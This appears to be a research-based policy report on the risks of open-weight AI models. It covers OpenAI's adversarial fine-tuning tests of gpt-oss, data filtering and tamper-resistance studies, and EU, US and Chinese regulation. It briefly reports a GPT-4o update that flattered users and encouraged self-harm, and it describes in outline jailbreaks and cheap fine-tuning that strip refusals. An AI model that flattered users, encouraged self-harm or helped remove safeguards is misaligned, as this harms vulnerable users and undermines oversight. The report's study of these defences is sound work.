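| Withdrawal | The developer turns the model off | Websites can remove the file, but other copies remain |
| Refusal training | Customers can sometimes trick the model but rarely change it | Users can train the refusals away |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

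Removing model files from sites such as Hugging Face still offers some protection. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes such removal as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a determined person can usually find another copy. Licence terms offer less protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes.

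Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed services. When the non-profit FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. These are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules on many subjects. But xAI and Google can fix such a weakness for every customer once they learn of it.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, remains in the weights after release, but further training can undo it at little cost. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can also weaken refusals by accident while fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose. A developer that tests only the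 published version's refusals therefore learns little about the worst that people could do with the model.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI tried a more demanding test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The two gpt-oss models were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the larger one, with 117 billion weights, runs on a single data-centre processor. OpenAI fine-tuned that model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b &amp; gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions it wanted to answer:

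1. Could an attacker fine-tune the model until it reached the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry, or in hacking?
2. Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

A model rated High in biology gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's rules require strong safeguards for highly capable models, and an open-weight developer can't keep most safeguards in place. OpenAI answered no to both questions and released the weights. The company also considers likely attackers and the available safeguards, so the answers did not strictly determine the decision.

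*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The team first trained a version that almost never refused but was just as capable. They then used reinforcement learning to specialize one version in biology, training it with a web browser, and another in hacking, training it on 264 security puzzles. OpenAI published neither version and described the training only in outline.

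For comparison, the team tested o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. It also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. These were the biology version's results:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | About the same | Better |
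| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Worse |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

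The hacking version barely improved on the original. It scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon.

### How much the gpt-oss tests prove

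Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison overstates gpt-oss's advantage over them. That doesn't weaken OpenAI's claim that the release added little. But on the last test in the table, gpt-oss beat all three open-weight rivals even before the extra training. OpenAI built that test from procedures that weren't online, so no model could have memorized the answers. On that test, the release did advance what open models could do. OpenAI's answer to its second question relies on the other tests.

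The answer to the first question depends on how hard the team tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that a different kind of training might have brought out more knowledge. In biology, the fine-tuned model was probably only slightly below the High threshold. It was about level with o3 in SecureBio's tests, and less than three weeks before the release OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High.

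OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It turned down three urgent ones:

- giving the model several tries at each step, and keeping the best, in every test
- dropping the published laboratory procedures from its danger thresholds, because they cover real laboratory problems imperfectly
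- measuring how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give

The first could have raised the scores, though where OpenAI did try it, in hacking, the gain was under four percentage points.

Developers can also answer "no" to the second question more easily as rivals publish more. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, and OpenAI cites them as evidence that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still reach a dangerous level. They therefore want developers to assess a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists.

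The hacking result was reassuring because gpt-oss was weak at hacking. A year later, GLM-5.3 could build working browser exploits as released, so its developer could hardly have had the same reassurance.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training hides knowledge that a model already has, but a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the text it used to train gpt-oss, and roughly halved its use of several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues saw little effect from this reduction. On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the reduction.

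A stricter filter worked much better in an experiment by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. Software searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92 percent of documents passed this way.
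2. A small language model reads the others and removes those that seem to contain knowledge related to biological threats.

The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document that fails the first. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to biological weapons. Some of the questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the answers alone, which left 868. They also used 1,076 questions in a harder format, in which the model has to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that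 format, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests.

The team then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), more than ten times as long as models protected only by extra training at the end. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that extra training, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

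A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well, so a search tool could make up for much of what they hadn't learned. But if a search finds the information easily, a person could have found it without the model. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped models from using supplied text this way. No combination of defences, however, withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

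Filtering also seems to do little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology as well, but this often raised their scores on the threat questions.

### Larger tests of filtering in 2026

Two later studies suggest that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. They could still teach the filtered models to refuse medical questions, despite the worry that a model might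 need to understand a subject to recognize what to refuse.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured what an attacker would have to pay to undo data filtering. The study trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Developers of such models usually publish the weights, and two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained without many viruses or viral proteins as a safeguard. In the experiment, filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79.

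Maiwald and colleagues made a similar estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. Its four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors, so one run took roughly:

17 hours × 2 processors ÷ 4 runs ≈ 8.5 processor-hours

They round this up to 10 hours, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. Someone who has the right text and knows how to fine-tune a model can therefore overcome even 10,000 steps of resistance cheaply.

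The text may be the harder part to get. WMDP's questions and related documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think genuinely dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. This difficulty protects specialized knowledge better than knowledge anyone can find in a public database.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. Most of these methods modify a model that has already been trained, and their developers often report that the protection withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The more resistant methods also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

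A November 2026 method starts during the original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to make each model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one:

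| Protection, on a model with about 1 billion weights | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
| The same, plus a standard method of erasing knowledge afterwards | 0.15 million |
| Removing individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times as long as filtering documents alone. For the smallest model tested, with 113 million weights, the factor was only 3, so the method may work better still on larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text that the model had originally learned from. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the attack takes:

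6 × 1.03 billion weights × 2.09 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 operations

An H100 working at its rated speed would finish in about 13 seconds.

The *Deep Ignorance* filter resisted far more text, but it wasn't necessarily a better defence. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which it can probably relearn faster than it can learn to answer questions about a subject. On medical questions, their suppressed models still did worse than the document-filtered ones at the end of the longest attack. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 describes a model before an attack. In the table, undoing token removal took only about twice as much fine-tuning as undoing document removal.

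### What nobody can yet do

Bengio and colleagues identify a key gap in the evidence on how well safeguards for open-weight models work in the real world. Attackers can retrain a model on harmful examples, and testers cannot reliably measure how well a safeguard would hold up. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, call robust protection for open-weight models an unsolved problem.

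Casper and colleagues, some of whom are also from the institute, list 16 open problems. They don't know whether a developer can make a model resistant enough to stop a serious attacker, since even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars. They also know of no tamper-resistant defence against a search tool. Most research has tested resistance only to fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways, such as merging it with another model.

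Hacking may be the hardest case for filtering training text. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it is unclear whether a developer could remove attackers' skills and keep defenders'. Filtering would also do little about skills that a model learns by practice, and Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 entirely through training after the base model was finished.

Some proposals would let a developer keep some control over a released model by holding some of its layers on the developer's own server, or by encrypting the model so that it works only with the developer's help. However, attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Casper and colleagues see these approaches only as possible steps before a full release.

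### What developers publish about safety

Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten widely used open-weight models from 2025. They chose the most popular 2025 model, as of October, from each of the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face.

| Safeguard | Models whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of what the model can do after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
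| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Release in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace modified copies | 0 of 10 |

The reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 covered data selection in only one to three sentences, while IBM's report on Granite 3.3 had a whole section on it. Four reports, including those on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, mentioned none of the five safeguards. A company may do more than it reports, and the most downloaded models aren't always the most capable. The count is also more than a year old. Z.ai has since held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing, a short form of staged release.

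Companies' published frameworks for handling dangerous abilities in their models are also uneven. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had a framework but had not published an assessment of its latest open-weight models against it. Mistral had published only a method for screening users' requests. Z.ai published no framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. As a result, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

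### What a developer can promise

A developer can honestly promise to test a model as an attacker would and to publish the results, including how much money and skill it assumed the attacker had. It can report how much fine-tuning its safeguards withstood. It can also promise to protect its own hosted version and to offer corrected weights if someone finds a fault.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't promise that people will use corrected weights, or that altered copies will refuse anything. It also can't promise that its test results will remain valid, because attackers will gain better methods and cheaper computing while the published weights stay the same. In August 2025, OpenAI could truthfully say that its own specialists had failed to bring gpt-oss up to its High capability threshold, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody ever would.

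A developer has the most control before release, so the most useful promise it can make is to withhold the weights if tests produce results it has specified in advance. OpenAI's first question comes close to such a promise, but to make it a firm commitment, OpenAI would have to say publicly that it will withhold any model that reaches High after hostile fine-tuning, even if a rival has already released an equally capable one.

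## Laws and trade controls on open-weight models

A law could make a developer's voluntary promise to test or withhold a model binding. By early December 2026, none of the European Union, the United States and China had banned publishing the weights of capable models, though the EU had attached duties to publication and China had drafted a licensing system. Nearly all existing and proposed rules apply to companies that develop, host or use models or supply the chips, and they do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

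### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, passed in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The developer must write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from writing the documentation and appointing a representative, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

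The licence has to let anyone get the model for free, use it for any purpose, modify it and pass it on, according to LexBlog. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and can't make money from it.

A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, compared with the 10^23 that Digital4Planet gives as the threshold for a general-purpose model. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough.

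The largest K2-Horizon model is probably below the threshold. The first and longest stage of its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and the later stages are unlikely to have added enough to reach it. If the model's licence meets the conditions, its developers have to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary.

Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, but K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so the rule of thumb for training compute shows how much text would take it over:

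10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Alibaba had already trained the much smaller Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens in 2024. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. K3 would not qualify for the exemption even if it were smaller, because its licence requires some businesses to get Moonshot's permission.

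Training compute only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. R1 nearly matched o1 in mathematics, yet DeepSeek trained its base model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 threshold. That estimate is based on 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion weights active for each token.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. No fine against an open-weight developer appears to have become public. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, not the open-source exemption.

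The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though that wouldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues found that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to users for open-weight models.

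The Commission's guidelines also cover people who modify a model. Someone who uses more than a third of the original training compute may become responsible for the new version as its provider. For a model just over the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Removing safeguards takes far less. If someone fine-tuned K3 on 305 million tokens, the most that the *Deep Ignorance* researchers used in their attacks, the computation would be:

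6 × 104 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations

That is less than 1/17,000 of what the guidelines require. The test is a reasonable way to decide who has built a substantially new model, but it will miss nearly everyone who makes an existing model more dangerous.

### American rules for developers

The US government has mostly supported open weights. In July 2024, the Commerce Department concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence on marginal risk and prepare to act on it. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open releases, partly so that the world would build on American models. It left developers to decide whether to release their models' weights.

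California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law doesn't give the state power to block a release.

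As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, according to ChinaTalk. SB 53 therefore didn't cover K3 or GLM-5.3, and California would have had trouble enforcing it against developers in Beijing even if it had. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, possibly including SB 53.

The main federal measure is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It instructs agencies to measure models' hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other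 trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The order does not mention open weights. The framework seems to exclude them, but the evidence is second-hand. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said that it would not apply to open-weight models. The White House finalized the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown.

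If the reports are right, the exemption is hard to defend on security grounds. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted on 5 August that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Nine days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Early testing is also more valuable for an open-weight model because the developer can't fix every copy after release. A better argument for the exemption is that Z.ai was unlikely to join a voluntary American scheme, so covering open weights would mainly have slowed American developers.

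### Switching off a closed model

The Commerce Department can restrict who uses a closed model. Ten days after the order, it sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

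Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. It restored Fable 5 nineteen days later, on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the use of export controls to suspend an entire service without a public process. The letter was still effective in the narrow sense that people lost access within hours.

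The department could not have done that to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the same month with weights that anyone could copy. American export rules also generally exclude published software and technology. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover open-weight models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The government never enforced that rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

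Congress could try to control the publication of model weights, but the Constitution might prevent it. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects software source code as speech. Weights are harder to classify because people can't read them as expressing anything. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open weights.

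### Chips rented abroad

Export controls are more effective before a model exists, because the chips needed to train it are physical goods from a few suppliers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that the controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but seemed free to rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to serve these companies. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, put into effect a rule against such rentals.

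The rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". It also covers companies based in Macau and in about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. A chip's rating is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

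990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 chips. The limit can be compared with past training runs:

| Training run | Computation | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A model the size of the largest Chinese ones | 2 × 10^25 operations | About two years |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 | 2,788,000 processor-hours | Five months |
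| R1-Zero and R1, the reasoning stage | 147,000 processor-hours | Eight days |

The first row assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed. DeepSeek's chips had about the same rated speed as H100s. A Chinese lab that depended on rented chips could therefore no longer train a new frontier model in reasonable time without a licence. It could still fine-tune an existing model, and could have run R1's entire reasoning stage in little more than a week. Newer models need much longer reinforcement learning, so the limit will restrict more of that work than the table shows.

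The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share workloads, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That should stop a lab from splitting one large run between sites, though perhaps not from renting unconnected sites for separate experiments. The rule also covers already installed chips if a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and that a licence is also required when an outside company trains a model for a Chinese firm on rented chips.

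The Bureau of Industry and Security's legal authority to restrict rentals of computing power is uncertain. It had previously advised that such rentals were not exports, and had supported a bill to give it power over them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited them. While restricting rentals, the bureau has loosened its controls on chip sales to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would deny licenses to sell China chips as advanced as NVIDIA's H200. It now considers each sale separately.

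The chip rule applies equally to Chinese labs that publish their weights and those that don't. It could encourage publication, because a lab without enough chips to serve foreign customers can publish its weights and let other companies run the model.

### Responses to distillation and to Chinese models

Accusations that Chinese labs distilled American models have led to threats but few legal consequences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government could sanction companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. By November, officials had not punished or restricted any Chinese AI company over the accusations, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation as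 of mid-October.

American developers have little legal recourse against copying. American copyright law doesn't protect text written entirely by a machine, so a developer's clearest claim is that a customer broke the terms of service. Those terms bind the customer, but not a stranger who later downloads a model trained on the copied text. Anthropic has therefore relied on technical measures. Zhou describes one called "preserved thinking", which stops customers from editing the conversation history to extract the model's reasoning.

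Trade sanctions have a similar limit. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military. The listing restricts American exports to the company, but Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later.

Other proposals target Americans who host or use Chinese models. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cited reports that officials had considered security warnings and an order making American hosts liable. The White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*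 (2026) reported. In November officials were discussing whether to make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.

A rule on hosts would have some effect on the use of models as large as K3, because most users depend on a hosting company that could lose its business by breaking the law. But users could still turn to hosts in other countries. OpenAI strategist Dean Ball, quoted in The Decoder, warned that scaring off the large cloud companies would "drive startups to sketchier providers".

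Legislators would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or an American start-up's improved version of one. Anyone could evade a ban that exempted models with small changes, while a ban that covered all modified versions would apply to a great deal of American software. China's Qwen models are the starting point for roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review.

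Many American companies oppose restrictions. In a July letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Dell signed another letter supporting open models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed a letter against regulating open models, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. Both sides have strong commercial interests, since NVIDIA and Microsoft profit when people run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models on price.

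### China's draft export controls

China could restrict the strongest open-weight models more effectively than the United States, because most of the developers of those models are Chinese. The Chinese government has generally supported open release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed services but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

In July 2026 the commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models, both closed and open-weight, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export a large model's weights if the model met any of three tests:

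- training compute of at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place among the world's ten best models in public evaluations

ChinaTalk found four Chinese models since mid-2024 that pass the second test, including K3, and none that pass the first. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, would need a licence as a large model only under the third test, which is broad because a model can qualify through performance, specialized ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. If that condition applies, the rule would cover fewer models.

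For now, the licence looks more like advance notice than a barrier. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, so developers could publish once they register, according to the Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rule becomes final.

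Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI technology that writes malicious code and evades detection, above set thresholds, among the ministry's proposed outright bans. Tools that help find vulnerabilities would need a licence. It isn't clear how officials would classify a general model such as GLM-5.3, which can do both kinds of work. An automatic licence presumably couldn't help a developer whose model fell under the ban.

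China's expanded export control list was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A temporary duty to register exports already applies, but it hasn't stopped releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports a state-media account's claim that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases.

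Chinese developers have nevertheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft may have influenced these decisions, but Alibaba was already keeping some strong models closed before October, and it earns more when customers have to use its own service.

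The draft rules would also make a closed service the easier way to reach foreign customers. Under the ministry's explanation, letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or a developer's online service doesn't count as an export, but providing it to a company that installs it abroad generally does. If automatic licences became harder to get, Chinese labs could keep selling access while publishing less. In November, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the export proposal as a sign that Beijing is allowing the outflow for now but could stop it.

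### Whom a rule can reach

| Point of control | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Can still test, change or withhold the model | One developer in a country without the rule can supply everyone |
| Website or cloud company that hosts the model | Most people can't run the largest models themselves | Foreign hosts, private copies and renamed versions |
| Chip supplier or data centre | Can delay a model that nobody has trained yet | No effect on existing weights, and little on cheap fine-tuning |
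| Business that uses the model | Established companies obey the law and fear bad publicity | Criminals don't disclose which model they use |
| Person who commits a crime with it | Applies to any model, open or closed | Usually comes after the harm |

A rule on developers would help most, because it would take effect while a dangerous model can still be changed or withheld. It would work best if the United States and China had similar rules, since nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from those two countries. But the current American framework reportedly leaves out open weights, while China's current draft controls them as exports and would do nothing about models already published.

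Criminal law is the only control in the table that doesn't depend on where a copy came from. In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The Atlantic Council favours this approach, which it calls regulating "conduct, not code". The difficulty is finding attackers and bringing them to court, often from another country. In October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

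## Whether holding models back buys useful time

Once a model's weights are public, laws and safeguards can do little about the copies, so the most important choice comes before release. A developer with a dangerous model can publish the weights, delay publishing them, or keep them closed permanently. Disagreements about this choice are mostly about who would gain from a release and whether anyone would use a delay well.

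### The case for restraint

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has done ordinary software far more good than harm. They doubt that this will hold for the most capable AI models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some future models could help cause extreme harm, such as a new biological weapon or an attack that shuts down a power grid.
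2. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
3. Release will help attackers more than defenders.
4. Developers can provide most of the benefits of openness in other ways.

They conclude that developers should withhold some models, at least at first, and perhaps publish them once society can cope better.

A flawed model is harder to repair than a flawed program. People usually have good reason to install a software update, because it fixes something that could hurt them. A safety update to a model often removes an ability instead, so criminals will refuse it, and harmless users who liked the old version may refuse it too.

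The claim that release favours attackers also comes from a comparison with software. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a program, attackers could often have found it themselves, and the program's maker can usually fix it completely and deliver the repair through automatic updates. Few attackers could have built a published model themselves, and stopping its misuse may require changes in how banks or laboratories work, which no software update can make. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative because the balance between attackers and defenders will differ from model to model.

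Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. A criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, test changes on equipment that patients depend on, and train its staff. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers skip the slow process by which organizations adopt technology, and that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences.

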